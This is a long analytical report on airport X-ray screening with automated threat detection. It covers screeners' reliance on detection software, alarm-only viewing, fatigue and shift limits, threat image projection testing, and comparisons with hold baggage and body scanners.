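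The screeners' d′ does not show that both groups became more willing to reject bags when they had the aid. The published averages imply that screeners found about 76% of weapons without the aid and 84% with it, while their false alarm rate rose from about 6% to 9%. The paper's discussion describes the opposite change, which is inconsistent with its own formula and figures. An airport might welcome more false alarms in return for fewer misses, because a miss is much worse than an unnecessary search, but screeners could have achieved something similar without an aid by rejecting more bags.

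Screeners followed the aid more often than students did, with compliance of 76% against 58% and reliance of 96% against 88%. Chavaillaz and colleagues, who had expected the reverse, suggest that screeners estimated the aid's reliability better and used it to confirm their own judgement. Alternatively, screeners may have agreed with the aid more often because both were usually right. A competent screener who ignored the aid would also reject most bags with a weapon and clear most harmless ones.

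Screeners were right to rely heavily on the aid in this experiment, because every unmarked bag was harmless. They rejected 4% of the unmarked bags unnecessarily. The experiment cannot show what screeners would do if the aid missed a knife, and an airport needs to know that before deciding whether screeners should view unmarked images.

The experiment also does not show whether direct or indirect cues are better, because participants chose their own settings and could change them, and three of the 15 screeners with the aid never turned it on. *Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018) compared direct cues, indirect cues and a free choice between settings, at low and high reliability. The 2019 paper cites that study as evidence that aids help untrained people find guns and knives. In principle, an indirect cue is less likely to keep a screener's eyes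 on the wrong object, since it marks none, but the screener must then find the knife without help.

### Test conditions and a working shift

The experiments differ in what they can show and in how common they made threats.

| Experiment | Images with a threat | Behaviour on correctly marked threats | Behaviour on threats the software missed | Behaviour on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hügli and colleagues (three versions of an EDS) | About 8–9% with explosives, inferred from the reported rates | Measured | Only as part of the overall hit rate | Measured |
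| Huegli and colleagues (bombs in electronics) | 12.5%, including 4.2% with bombs | Measured | Measured on four bombs per group | Measured |
| Huegli and colleagues (misplaced alarms) | 24%, including 12% with bombs | Measured | Only as part of the overall hit rate | Measured |
| Chavaillaz and colleagues (screeners and students) | 50% | Measured | None occurred | Measured |

At airports, threat image projection and covert tests raise the share of images with any prohibited item to about 2–4%. Every experiment in the table therefore had a higher share of threats than screeners meet at work, even counting the artificial ones. Researchers use these higher rates because screeners would otherwise have to view thousands of images before there were enough unmarked bombs to analyse.

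In the experiment by Hügli and colleagues, the first version of the EDS had a positive predictive value of 30%, meaning that 30% of its alarms were correct. If only 1.5% of images contained a real or simulated explosive, that share would fall to about 6%. If screeners respond to this share, they would probably ignore even more correct alarms at an airport than they did in the experiment.

Misses by the software would also be rarer. With a hit rate of 75% and explosives in 1.5% of images, a screener would see an unmarked explosive about once in 267 images, compared with once in 96 in the experiment with bombs in electronics. Longer periods without a miss give screeners more reason to expect unmarked bags to be harmless, and more time to become complacent.

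Another limitation is that sessions lasted only about 60 to 90 minutes, including instructions and breaks. Screeners in the two later EDS experiments also knew the software's hit and false alarm rates and practised with feedback. Someone who has just learned that the software misses a quarter of bombs, and who knows that researchers are recording every answer, has good reasons to search carefully. A screener who has used the software for six months without noticing a miss may behave differently. A short test that finds little complacency is therefore much weaker evidence about long-term use than one that finds complacency.

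Screeners could perform better at real airports than in these experiments, because they may take a passenger's bag more seriously than a test image, and newer scanners let them rotate a three-dimensional image. Schwaninger co-wrote the papers on all four experiments in the table, so a study by a different group that tested APID software on CT scanners with rare threats would add more than another similar experiment.

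### Training and information

How well training corrects ignored alarms and overreliance probably depends on whether the image contains the evidence a screener needs. Practice can teach screeners to recognise a folding knife from an unusual angle or to keep searching after dismissing an alarm, but not to see what a block the software has flagged is made of.

Explaining the software is not enough by itself, according to Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025) in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*. They randomly assigned 33 screeners to receive basic or detailed information about APID software, then tested their knowledge and asked them to explain images on which the software had made correct and incorrect suggestions. The explanations showed how well each screener understood how the software reaches a result and why it might be wrong (their mental model).

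Screeners with detailed information scored higher on the knowledge test, but their mental models were no better and they did not trust the software more. In this group, screeners who liked working with technology trusted the software more than those who did not. Staufer and colleagues infer that detailed information may raise trust among screeners who like working with technology and lower it among those who do not. This inference needs further testing because the study had only 33 screeners split between two groups. With so few participants, it could also easily have missed a modest improvement in mental models.

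The study did not measure how many threats screeners found or how they treated alarms during screening. Higher trust would not necessarily have changed either. Huegli and colleagues found no significant relationship between screeners' trust ratings and their compliance or reliance, and Chavaillaz and colleagues found one only between trust and compliance among students. Screeners' stated trust in the software may therefore be a poor way for an airport to judge training.

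Staufer and colleagues suggest discussing examples of the software's decisions with screeners and letting them gain experience with it in computer-based or on-the-job training. This seems more promising than another information sheet, but short practice has limits. In the experiment with bombs in electronics, screeners had practised on 56 images with feedback and still ignored about half of the correct alarms. The experiment cannot show whether the practice helped, because every group received it. A test of training would compare how trained and untrained screeners respond to correct alarms, false alarms and threats the software did not mark. A course that only encourages screeners to accept more alarms could look successful even if they sent many more harmless bags to be searched.

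### Graded alarms

A graded alarm indicates how confident the software is, so that the screener can treat weak and strong alarms differently. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) tested this in a simulation of subway rather than airport security. Zhou recruited 21 graduate students and analysed the results of 18. They looked for knives, guns, scissors and cutters in X-ray images, with nine seconds per image. Threats appeared in 30% of the images.

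Each participant worked with three kinds of advice. A binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe". A graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain results. The third kind, which Zhou calls an automated decision, hid the images that the software judged safe, much like alarm-only viewing. The software was correct on 70%, 80% or 90% of images, with six participants at each level.

| Software's reliability | d′ of the software alone | Approximate d′ of participants with binary alarms |
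|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 2.8 |

With binary alarms, participants did better than the software at every reliability level, but their advantage shrank as the software improved. With graded alarms, participants performed best at 80% reliability, and their d′ fell to 1.87 at 90%, well below that of the software alone. The difference between binary and graded alarms was statistically significant only at 90%, the highest level.

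This result is surprising because the graded alarm contains all the information in the binary one and more. A participant could have treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", and done just as well. The extra categories may have encouraged participants to overrule the software when it was usually right. With six people at each level, a few unusual results could also have had a large effect.

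Zhou also excluded one participant whose accuracy was lower than the software's. This makes the remaining participants more likely to outperform the software, so the advantage with binary alarms may be somewhat overstated.

The intermediate categories might help even less at an airport. At 90% reliability, "Danger" appeared on 24 of 30 images with a threat and 3 of 70 without one, so it multiplied the odds of a threat by about 19. "Warning" appeared on 3 of the 30 and 4 of the 70, so it multiplied the odds by only 1.75. If one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon, a bag labeled "Warning" would still almost certainly be harmless. Graded alarms would probably be more useful if each grade came with its own instruction, such as sending every "Danger" bag to search and letting a screener resolve each "Warning".

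The experiment's only evidence about automated decisions is participants' opinions. Zhou did not compare performance under this arrangement with the other two because hiding images changes the task. At 70% reliability, participants considered it unacceptable and wanted to check the safe images themselves. At 90%, they gave it the highest trust ratings, though the only statistically significant trust comparison was for perceived reliability at that level. Despite the participants' confidence, the software still hid 3 of the 30 images with a threat at 90% reliability.

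### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another possible remedy is to show the screener an unmarked image first, and to reveal whether the software has raised an alarm only after the screener has recorded a decision to clear or reject the bag. The screener then cannot use the absence of an alarm as a shortcut when making that decision. None of the experiments with aided screeners described above tested this procedure. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley varied when the software's diagnosis appeared and found performance about equally inefficient each time, so a change in timing may not help much by itself.

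Whether the screener can change the first decision is probably more important. If they can, they may still cancel a correct alarm, so deciding first would protect against overreliance but not against the cry wolf effect. If they cannot, and the bag is searched whenever either the screener or the software rejects it, the procedure protects against both.

This rule leads to more searches. If the screener and software from the signal detection example make independent errors, the rule would find 98% of threats and reject about 9.8% of harmless bags. A screener who combined the same evidence ideally would find 93% of threats and reject only 2.1% of harmless bags. The real detection rate under the rule would also be lower than 98%, because the screener and software would miss some of the same threats. A screener who knows that the software will check the bag next might also look less carefully,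 even without seeing its result.

The procedure would not necessarily take twice as long, because only the bags that the software has marked need a second look. It works only where screeners view every image. If they view only images with alarms, they know there has been an alarm as soon as an image appears.

For a random sample of bags, including test bags with known threats, an airport could hide the software's marks until the screener has made a first decision. It could then estimate how often screeners and software miss the same threats. It could also check whether its screeners miss more when they can see that the software has found nothing, by comparing their first decisions with the results on similar test bags whose marks were visible from the start.

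## The screener's job when only alarms are shown

In the experiments described so far, airport screeners viewed every image, whether or not the software had marked it. When only alarms are shown, screeners see a small share of the images. This affects the pace of their work, the practice they get and how an airport can measure their performance.

### How the pace changes

A field trial shows the usual pace. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports on 41 screeners at an international airport who viewed cabin baggage images in a room near the checkpoint. In the larger of the two groups, the averages work out at about seven images a minute, or 425 an hour. The screeners averaged 3.6 seconds per decision, so they were looking at images for about 42% of the time. They probably spent much of the rest waiting.

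If the EDS and the APID software together raise false alarms on 12.6% of bags, as in the earlier example, one lane produces about 54 images an hour for the screener, or one every 67 seconds. Even if each image takes 15 seconds to review, the screener spends only about 13 minutes of the hour looking at images.

Sources disagree about how long screeners should spend on an alarm. Point FWD, in *Human-machine interaction in future AvSec screening*, expects analysis to become faster because screeners can concentrate on the marked area instead of the complete image. For explosives alarms, CASRA (2025) recommends searching the complete image, since a false alarm can make screeners miss a knife elsewhere in the bag. CASRA's advice is safer, so airports should not count on saving time per image.

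An airport can reduce the waiting by sending images from several lanes to the same screeners. The next table applies the figures above to ten lanes. For the pooled arrangements, it assumes enough screeners that each spends at most two-thirds of their time looking at images.

| Arrangement at ten lanes | Screeners viewing | Images per screener per hour | Time from one image to the next | Share of time spent looking |
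|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every image, one screener per lane | 10 | 425 | 8 seconds | 42% |
| Every image, pooled | 7 | 607 | 6 seconds | 61% |
| Alarms only, one screener per lane | 10 | 54 | 67 seconds | 22% |
| Alarms only, pooled | 4 | 134 | 27 seconds | 56% |

A screener who sees only alarms can have long gaps between images or a fairly steady flow, depending on how many lanes share that screener. Claims about how alarm-only viewing affects attention mean little unless they state the number of lanes per screener.

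### Rare threats and frequent false alarms

People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when such targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in visual search experiments in 2005 and 2007.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes*, found the same effect in professional screeners when they varied the share of images with a threat in a one-hour laboratory task. The screeners were no worse at telling threats from harmless objects, but they needed more evidence before they rejected a bag.

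The usual measure of accuracy, d′, can hide this because it assumes that the evidence varies as much for harmless bags as for bags with a threat. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) prefers a measure that allows for more variation among bags with a threat. It is based on the model z(hit rate) = a + 0.6 × z(false alarm rate), where a stays the same as long as the screener's ability does.

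A screener who finds 80% of threats and rejects 5% of harmless bags has an a of 1.83. If threats become rarer and the same screener rejects only 1% of harmless bags, the hit rate falls to 67% with no loss of ability. But d′, calculated the usual way, would rise from 2.49 to 2.76, as if the screener had improved.

Alarm-only viewing makes threats more common among the images that a screener views, but they are still rare. If one bag in 10,000 contains a weapon and the software finds 90% of them, about one viewed image in 1,400 contains a weapon, seven times the share when the screener views every bag. With one screener per lane, the screener would also see a weapon slightly less often, about once in 26 hours of viewing instead of once in 24, because the screener never sees the weapons that the software misses.

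The right response to an alarm is almost always to cancel it. The earlier experiments showed that screeners often ignore correct alarms when many alarms are false, and the low-prevalence effect also makes them more likely to release the bag. So alarm-only viewing seems mostly to replace one source of excessive reluctance to reject bags with another. Its one advantage is that the mark directs the screener to an object they might never have looked at.

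This is an inference from separate findings. None of the experiments described here tested it directly by having screeners work under both arrangements with the same bags and equally rare threats.

### Time on task, workload and night shifts

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for something that seldom happens. In classic laboratory studies, people watched for simple signals, and their performance often fell after about 15 minutes. Two common explanations for this decline lead to opposite predictions about showing screeners only alarms. In resource theory, sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources, so viewing fewer images should help. In underload theory, monotony makes attention lapse, so viewing fewer images could make performance worse.

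The results of the field trial do not favour either underload theory or resource theory. For 18 weeks, 22 screeners could view images for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups found almost the same share of artificial threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. In the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when images arrived quickly, which is the reverse of what underload theory predicts. But the screeners also became faster and rejected fewer bags over time, which resource theory does not explain.

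Buser and colleagues think a third account fits better. Rubinstein proposed in 2020 that people unconsciously save mental effort by searching more briefly, and so decide more often that there is no target. Saving effort matters more when there are many images to search.

This may become a problem even at a moderate pace. At another airport, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found that when screeners viewed more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. In the table above, screeners who view every image from a shared pool receive about ten a minute. Pooling without alarm-only viewing could therefore lead screeners to miss more threats.

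The trial is weak evidence that a low workload is harmless. Low workload in the trial probably still meant several images a minute, while alarm-only viewing at a single lane would provide about one. The screeners could also stop whenever they felt tired. Their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, so the results for the end of the hour come only from sessions that a screener chose to continue.

The largest study of night work, summarised in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 33*, has a similar limitation. It covered 1,437 screeners at a European airport and used nearly four million responses recorded by the threat image projection system. The researchers compared shifts that started between midnight and 3 a.m., 3 and 6 a.m., and 6 and 8 a.m. They compared performance during the same hours to separate the effect of the shift from that of the time of day.

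Hit rates did not differ significantly between the shifts, and detection showed no sign of following the body clock. False alarms were more common by about 2% on night shifts and 3% on early morning shifts. Only the screeners' speed varied with the time of day. This is good evidence that night work does not seriously harm detection in ordinary screening. It is weaker evidence about a screener who sits in a quiet room at 4 a.m. and waits several minutes for each alarm.

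### Whether the 20-minute limit fits

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), cabin baggage screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes without reviewing any. This requirement applies only when the flow of images is uninterrupted.

The number has a weak basis. Buser and colleagues report that it did not come from research on X-ray images, and an airport security expert told them it probably came from vigilance studies. They suggest that 30 to 40 minutes could be feasible if trials at other airports, and then at busy checkpoints, give similar results. Screeners in the trial considered about 32 minutes ideal and said it became difficult to continue after about 39.

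For alarm-only viewing, the condition about an uninterrupted flow matters more than the 20-minute limit itself. With one alarm every 67 seconds, an airport could argue that the flow is interrupted and leave a screener at the desk for hours, since the rule protects screeners from too many images but not from long waits between them. In a busy pooled room the limit might well apply, even though the screener would view about 45 images in 20 minutes instead of about 140.

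A rule for intermittent work would have to limit the total time at the position, including waiting. It could also set a minimum pace, below which the airport must pool more lanes or give the screener other work. No good evidence yet supports a particular time limit, so keeping the present rotation would be the cautious choice. Rotation may also reduce distress. In the 2020 laboratory study, screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress, although breaks made no difference to performance over an hour.

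### Measuring performance with artificial threats

Threat image projection (TIP) is the main way airports measure screeners' performance at work. The system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1–4% of images. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was artificial. If it was, the screener views the bag again without it. The system records every hit and miss, and European rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

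Research published in 2025 largely supports this use. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They first examined the reliability of screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 artificial threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 if the average hit rate was below 90%. They consider 0.7 the minimum for a first indication and recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the screener.

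They then checked whether the scores were valid by comparing them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items to the checkpoint. Screeners with better TIP scores were more likely to find the real items. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found this relationship in one data set but not another, so the larger study is a useful confirmation.

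In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners view 600 TIP images from an airport. In about one image in six, the artificial threat was visibly out of place, for instance lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. These items were easier to find, but the effect was small. Without them, the share of missed items at that airport would have risen from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. Misalignment was much more common with loose items in a tray than inside bags, so the researchers recommend projecting threats into moderately full bags.

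Alarm-only viewing creates harder problems because the software cannot mark a knife that the system adds to the image after the software has analysed it. The image would then either never reach the screener or arrive without an alarm, which would show the screener that the knife had been added. If the system added the knife to an image of a bag that already had an alarm, the mark would be on the wrong object.

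Complete prerecorded images are a better solution. Hold baggage systems use them, and so did the airport in the study of night work. An airport could pack test bags, scan them and run the scans through its own software, so that the alarms are genuine. Staff can remove unrealistic images beforehand. They can also include harmless bags, so that the system measures screeners' false alarms as well as their hits. If screeners see only alarms, the harmless bags should be ones that the software wrongly flags.

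Screeners would also see too few artificial threats. In the field trial, screeners with normal sessions each viewed about 7,800 images in about four months, including 175 artificial threats. If they had viewed only 12.6% of those images, and artificial threats had remained equally common, they would have seen about 22 in that time, or 33 in six months.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long: r₂ = k·r₁/(1 + (k − 1)·r₁). If 100 artificial threats give a reliability of 0.7, then 33 give about 0.43, so more than half of the variation between scores would be due to chance. A reliability of 0.8 requires about 170 artificial threats. Marks on the images might also raise hit rates above 90%, which would require even more.

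To show each screener 175 artificial threats in four months, the airport would have to make them about 15% of the viewed images. As a useful side effect, threats would no longer be rare on screen. Screeners would probably reject more bags as a result, including harmless ones, but the number of searches could still be small because screeners view so few images.

The scanners in the 2025 study had no automated explosives detection, so the study shows that TIP measures how well screeners search unmarked images. Studies still need to test whether it also measures how well they judge alarms. TIP can measure only the screeners, so the airport still needs test bags to check the software.

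### Keeping the ability to view every image

If an authority withdraws approval from the software, or a server fails, screeners have to view every image again. They then have to find a knife without the software marking it, and recognise within seconds that an ordinary full bag is harmless. Resolving alarms gives them little practice at either. At the rates in the field trial, a screener who views only alarms would see fewer than 1,000 images in four months instead of about 7,800.

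How quickly the skill fades is unclear, because these studies followed screeners who used it every week. Training can probably replace some of the lost practice. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which screeners' performance depended on the amount and quality of their computer-based training.

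Point FWD argues that recurrent training should shift towards alarm resolution once software clears bags. That makes sense for daily work, but it would weaken the skill screeners need when the software is unavailable. Some of the required training would have to use unmarked images, even if screeners rarely see them at work.

Regular periods of full viewing would be closer to the real task. One lane could, for example, send every image to a screener for an hour a day and hide the software's marks until the screener has decided. Screeners would practise on real luggage, and the airport would get a second check on bags the software had cleared. The airport would also get TIP scores for unaided search, but it would need about 100 more artificial threats per screener to make those scores reliable.

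Even skilled screeners can't view every image if there are too few of them. With the ten lanes in the table, an airport that had cut its pooled room to four screeners would need ten to view every image at the usual pace. It would need at least seven even if they worked at ten images a minute, and they would have little recent practice. The airport could take people from the search tables, but in the earlier example full viewing also produced nearly three times as many searches as alarm-only viewing.

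### Remote and pooled viewing rooms

An airport that pools its images can place the viewing stations beside the lanes or in a separate room. Latscha and colleagues compared the two settings at a European airport where the same 1,482 screeners worked in both. Noise averaged 65 decibels at the checkpoint and 32 in the remote room, where screeners also had no impatient passengers in front of them.

The data covered 642,035 artificial threats. Screeners missed 13.07% of those shown at the checkpoint. Their hit rate was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room, so their miss rate was about 9% lower there. They also spent about 0.6 seconds longer in the remote room on images in which they missed a threat.

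The system did not record false alarms, so the remote screeners may simply have been more willing to reject a bag, perhaps because they did not see the queue that a search creates. Their hit rate also fell during a session about as much as it did at the checkpoint, so a quiet room does not remove the effect of time on task.

In the table, pooling alone reduces the number of screeners from ten to seven, and alarm-only viewing reduces it further to four. A supplier that compares a pooled alarm-only room with one screener per lane therefore credits its software with some savings that an airport could get from pooling alone.

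Remote work also has drawbacks. Screeners lose time walking to and from the checkpoint when they rotate, which is one reason airports want longer sessions. They also cannot help at the lane while they wait for an alarm. Point FWD suggests having the same people resolve alarms for cabin and hold baggage, which would fill the gaps without anyone leaving the room. Alternatively, it suggests combining alarm resolution with passenger screening. This would keep people active, but a tray might have to wait until the screener had finished with a passenger.

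### Less fatigue or less engagement

Advocates of alarm-only viewing often argue that people who view fewer images tire less and judge each one better. Simpson, the director of training at Smiths Detection, is less confident. In *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation*, she warns of "long periods of low engagement, punctuated by high-consequence decision-making". Because she works for a supplier, she has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. She adds that standard breaks often fail to address the mental load, though the summary of her white paper gives no measurements.

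The studies of time on task give an idea of how much rest could improve a screener's performance. Meuter and Lacherez found a loss of two percentage points after 20 minutes at a high pace. Suppose alarm-only viewing avoided that entire loss, so that screeners judged marked threats correctly two percentage points more often than under operator assist. If the software finds 90% of threats, the formula from the earlier section shows that operator assist would still stop more threats if screeners found over 9 × 0.02 = 18% of the threats the software missed.

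In the experiment with bombs in electronics, screeners found 18% of the unmarked bombs in bags and 40% in trays. At those rates, less fatigue would roughly make up for the lost second look with bags but not with trays. Two points is also a generous estimate of the loss from fatigue, which builds up during the session and occurs only at a high pace.

If Simpson's concern is right, even that gain could be smaller, because a bored screener might judge alarms less accurately than a busy one. Pooling enough lanes to provide a steady flow of alarms should reduce the risk, but a small airport may not have enough bags at night. The airport could test whether waiting affects its screeners by comparing how often they cancel correct artificial alarms after ten seconds and after ten minutes without an alarm.

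## Where machines already clear alone: hold baggage and body scanners

Scanners already clear most hold baggage, the suitcases that passengers check in, without anyone seeing an image. Screeners routinely look only at the bags that set off an alarm. Body scanners work similarly. If the software finds nothing, the passenger walks on without an officer having looked at an image of them. Smiths Detection argues that alarm-only viewing has proved effective for hold baggage and should work equally well at the checkpoint.

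### One suitcase, level by level

TSA's *Planning Guidelines and Design Standards for Checked Baggage Inspection Systems* (2015) sets out up to four levels of screening for systems built into an airport's conveyor belts.

At Level 1, an EDS scans the suitcase. *Overview of Deployed EDS Technologies* (Martz and Crawford, 2009) explains that the software separates the scan into objects and compares each object's density, and on some machines its atomic number, with the values of known explosives. If the values match and the object has enough mass, the software raises an alarm. Most suitcases trigger no alarm, so their screening ends here and the belt carries them towards the aircraft.

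If the shampoo does trigger an alarm, the image goes to a screener in another room for Level 2, on-screen resolution, while the suitcase keeps moving. The screener typically has up to 45 seconds, and TSA plans for an average of 20. The room may one day serve several airports, since TSA envisages regional on-screen resolution in its *Checked Baggage Roadmap*.

A suitcase that the screener does not clear goes to Level 3, a search room. An officer there calls up the image, finds the marked bottles and swabs them for traces of explosive. This resolves most of the remaining alarms. The few left go to Level 4, which typically involves the local police.

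A suitcase reaches the aircraft only after a positive decision to clear it. It goes to the search room if the screener runs out of time, if the belt's tracking system can no longer identify it, if it is too large for the scanner, or if it contains something too dense for the X-rays.

### Computed tomography at the first level

The United States relied on CT early. TSA had to screen all checked baggage for explosives by the end of 2003 and installed CT scanners and trace detection machines to do so, according to *Aviation Security* (2005), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office.

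Europe first screened hold baggage with flat X-ray images. BEUMER Group's *ECAC Standard 3* (2024), a white paper from a baggage-system supplier, says that airports began using ECAC Standard 1 equipment in 2002 and that all of them had to have it from 2007. Airports used CT only to resolve alarms until Standard 3 brought it to Level 1. AviationSouk's *Hold-baggage screening*, a page on an equipment marketplace, gives deadlines for this change of 2018 in the United Kingdom and 2020 in the rest of Europe, with some exceptions until 2022.

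CT suits automatic clearing because it calculates a value for each small part of a suitcase, so the software can analyze shampoo separately from the shoes behind it. Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger (2018), in *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage*, credit CT with better automated detection and higher bag throughput.

CT also helps the screener at Level 2. CASRA reports a 2025 study by Latscha and colleagues in which screeners detected more with three-dimensional images than with flat ones of the same quality, especially in complex bags. Screeners could take longer over each image, but the lower false alarm rate of CT systems made the process more efficient overall.

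ECAC's public list of approved hold baggage scanners, updated in July 2026, includes Standard 3 approvals dating back to 2010. These approvals are about as narrow as those for APID software. For example, ECAC approves one Leidos scanner at Standard 3.1 for suitcases lying directly on the belt but at Standard 3 for suitcases in trays, even though the hardware and algorithm are the same. An airport therefore cannot assume that an approval for one arrangement covers another.

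### Alarm rates and the work they cause

Alarm rates for individual machines are restricted, but Merzbacher (2015), in *Capability Gaps and Secondary Screening*, published an estimate for the United States. He used alarm rates from scanners made by Morpho Detection, whose machines handled about half of the country's checked bags. Between 15% and 35% of bags raised an alarm. He assumed that screeners clear half of the alarms on screen and that a search takes four minutes. The last column of the table follows from his figures.

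| What happens to the bag | Bags a year | Time per bag | Staff time a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software clears it | 292 million | About 3 seconds in the scanner | None |
| A screener views the image | 100 million | 20 seconds | 0.6 million hours |
| An officer searches it | 58 million | 4 minutes | 3.9 million hours |

The rows add up to more than the estimate's 400 million bags because 50 million bags go through both viewing and search. Another 8 million go straight to search because the X-rays cannot penetrate something inside. Of all the bags, 73% leave for the aircraft without anyone viewing their images, and officers search 14.5%. Merzbacher also gives figures for one day at a busy international terminal, where about 8,400 of 25,000 bags raised an alarm and 4,700 went to search, which took 313 hours of work.

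Viewing every image for 20 seconds would take 2.2 million hours, so automatic clearing saves about 1.7 million. On-screen resolution saves even more, because it takes 0.6 million hours but avoids 50 million searches that would take 3.3 million. Much of the efficiency of hold baggage screening therefore comes from people cancelling alarms. But in the earlier experiments with cabin baggage, screeners cancelled around half of the correct alarms on bombs in electronics. Merzbacher raises the same problem when he asks what good an alarm is if a later step discards it.

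European figures are harder to find. Smiths Detection, which supplies both markets, reports in a brochure that false alarm rates have fallen from 20% to 4% where a second machine examines the alarms. That machine uses X-ray diffraction to identify substances from their molecular structure, and it clears harmless objects automatically. At 4%, few bags would need a screener. This is a supplier's figure for its own product, but it suggests a way to reduce searches without relying on people to recognise materials by eye.

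### From body images to a generic outline

A millimetre-wave body scanner sends radio waves over the surface of the body and produces a three-dimensional image, which can reveal objects under clothing that a metal detector would miss. TSA sped up its installation of body scanners after a man tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 on 25 December 2009. According to GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014), an officer in a separate room, who could not see the passengers, looked at each image and told a colleague at the scanner whether the passenger needed further screening.

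Many people still objected to images of their bodies. In October 2008, the European Parliament had asked for a closer assessment of how scanners affected human rights, privacy, dignity and data protection (European Commission, 2011).

The European Commission's 2015 rules put more conditions on scanners with a human reviewer than on automatic ones. With a reviewer, the passenger's face had to be blurred, the reviewer had to sit where they could not see the passenger, and nobody could bring a recording device into that room. Passengers could also choose the reviewer's gender. Both kinds had to keep passengers anonymous and could not store images. Passengers could refuse either and have a hand search instead.

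The United States went further and required automation. A law enacted in February 2012 gave TSA until 1 June of that year to equip every body scanner with software that shows a generic outline instead of the passenger's body. The law let TSA extend the deadline if the software was not substantially as effective as the previous system or needed more testing, and TSA extended it to 1 June 2013.

The millimetre-wave scanners met the deadline. The manufacturer of the backscatter scanners, which make images from low-level X-rays, could not develop the software in time. TSA ended its contract with the company, removed all of the company's scanners from airports, and replaced the frequently used ones with millimetre-wave machines.

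An officer beside the scanner now sees an outline that looks the same for everyone, with a box wherever the software has found something. GAO explained in later testimony that the officer pats down that part of the passenger's body and in some cases also tests for traces of explosive. A passenger without a box can go. This is automatic clearing with direct search, and the officer has no body image to use for cancelling an alarm.

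Privacy concerns drove the change, so the mandate is weak evidence that software detects more than people do. In a classified report, GAO compared how well the two systems detected threats, but it had to leave the comparison out of the public version.

### False alarms on passengers

Early versions of the body scanner software raised many false alarms. Before American airports adopted it, Defense Daily's *ATR Capability For Body Imagers Still High On False Alarms* reported that Schiphol airport in Amsterdam had 70–80% "false alarms or nuisance alarms", which a TSA official considered unacceptable for the United States. The figure could mean that the software stopped 70–80% of harmless passengers, in which case it would have saved few searches, or that 70–80% of its alarms were false, which would have made it far more accurate than baggage scanners, where almost every alarm is false.

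GAO analysed American laboratory tests from 2009 to 2012 and found that the software had a higher false alarm rate than the officers who had viewed body images. The rate was higher for overweight and obese passengers than for those of normal weight, and it was also higher for people wearing turbans or wigs. TSA did not analyse false alarms at airports, although the scanners recorded how many passengers set off an alarm and where on the body.

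Even complete records would have been hard to interpret. If an officer pats down the marked area and finds nothing, either the software was wrong or the officer missed the object. Only tests in which the testers know what the passenger is carrying can show which happened.

TSA later introduced an algorithm that halved the false alarm rate, according to Gould's testimony in Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*. Gould said that detection also improved, which a higher alarm threshold alone could not achieve. Without the original rate, we cannot calculate how many searches the change avoided. It would be ten per hundred passengers if the original rate was 20%, but only two if it was 4%.

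Some people can also remain much more likely to be searched even when the average improves. According to HSToday, GAO reported in November 2022 that TSA officials at four airports and representatives of seven organisations, including the Sikh Coalition, said the scanners can refer certain passengers for extra screening more often than others.

### How cabin baggage differs

| | Hold baggage | Body scanner | Cabin baggage |
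|---|---|---|---|
| What the software looks for | Explosives | Unexpected objects on the body | Explosives and many kinds of weapon |
| Access to a missed item in flight | None | Immediate | Immediate |
| Who resolves an alarm first | A screener at a screen | An officer with a pat-down | Depends on the concept of operations |
| Passenger during a search | Absent | Present | Present |
| Main cost of a false alarm | Staff time | An intrusive search | Staff time and a queue |

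The comparison with hold baggage is closest for explosives. Passenger Terminal Today reports that any EDS that meets European cabin baggage standard C1, C2 or C3 automatically counts as meeting hold baggage Standard 3. If Standard 3 is good enough for clearing a suitcase, there is a fair case for letting a cabin scanner that also meets it clear a backpack for explosives.

A good record with hold baggage or body scanners provides little evidence of how well software can find weapons in cabin bags, because neither involves that task. Hold baggage software compares materials and does not need to find a kitchen knife, which passengers may generally pack in a suitcase. Body scanner software detects objects where there should be only a body and clothes, and passengers have already emptied their pockets. APID software must distinguish a folded knife from a pen in a backpack full of ordinary objects.

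Screeners look for knives in cabin bags mainly because passengers can reach those bags in flight. Smiths Detection itself concedes that this access makes checkpoint screening "particularly complex". But passengers can also reach anything a body scanner misses, and authorities still let the scanner's software clear people alone. Access therefore makes a miss more dangerous, but it has not ruled out automatic clearing.

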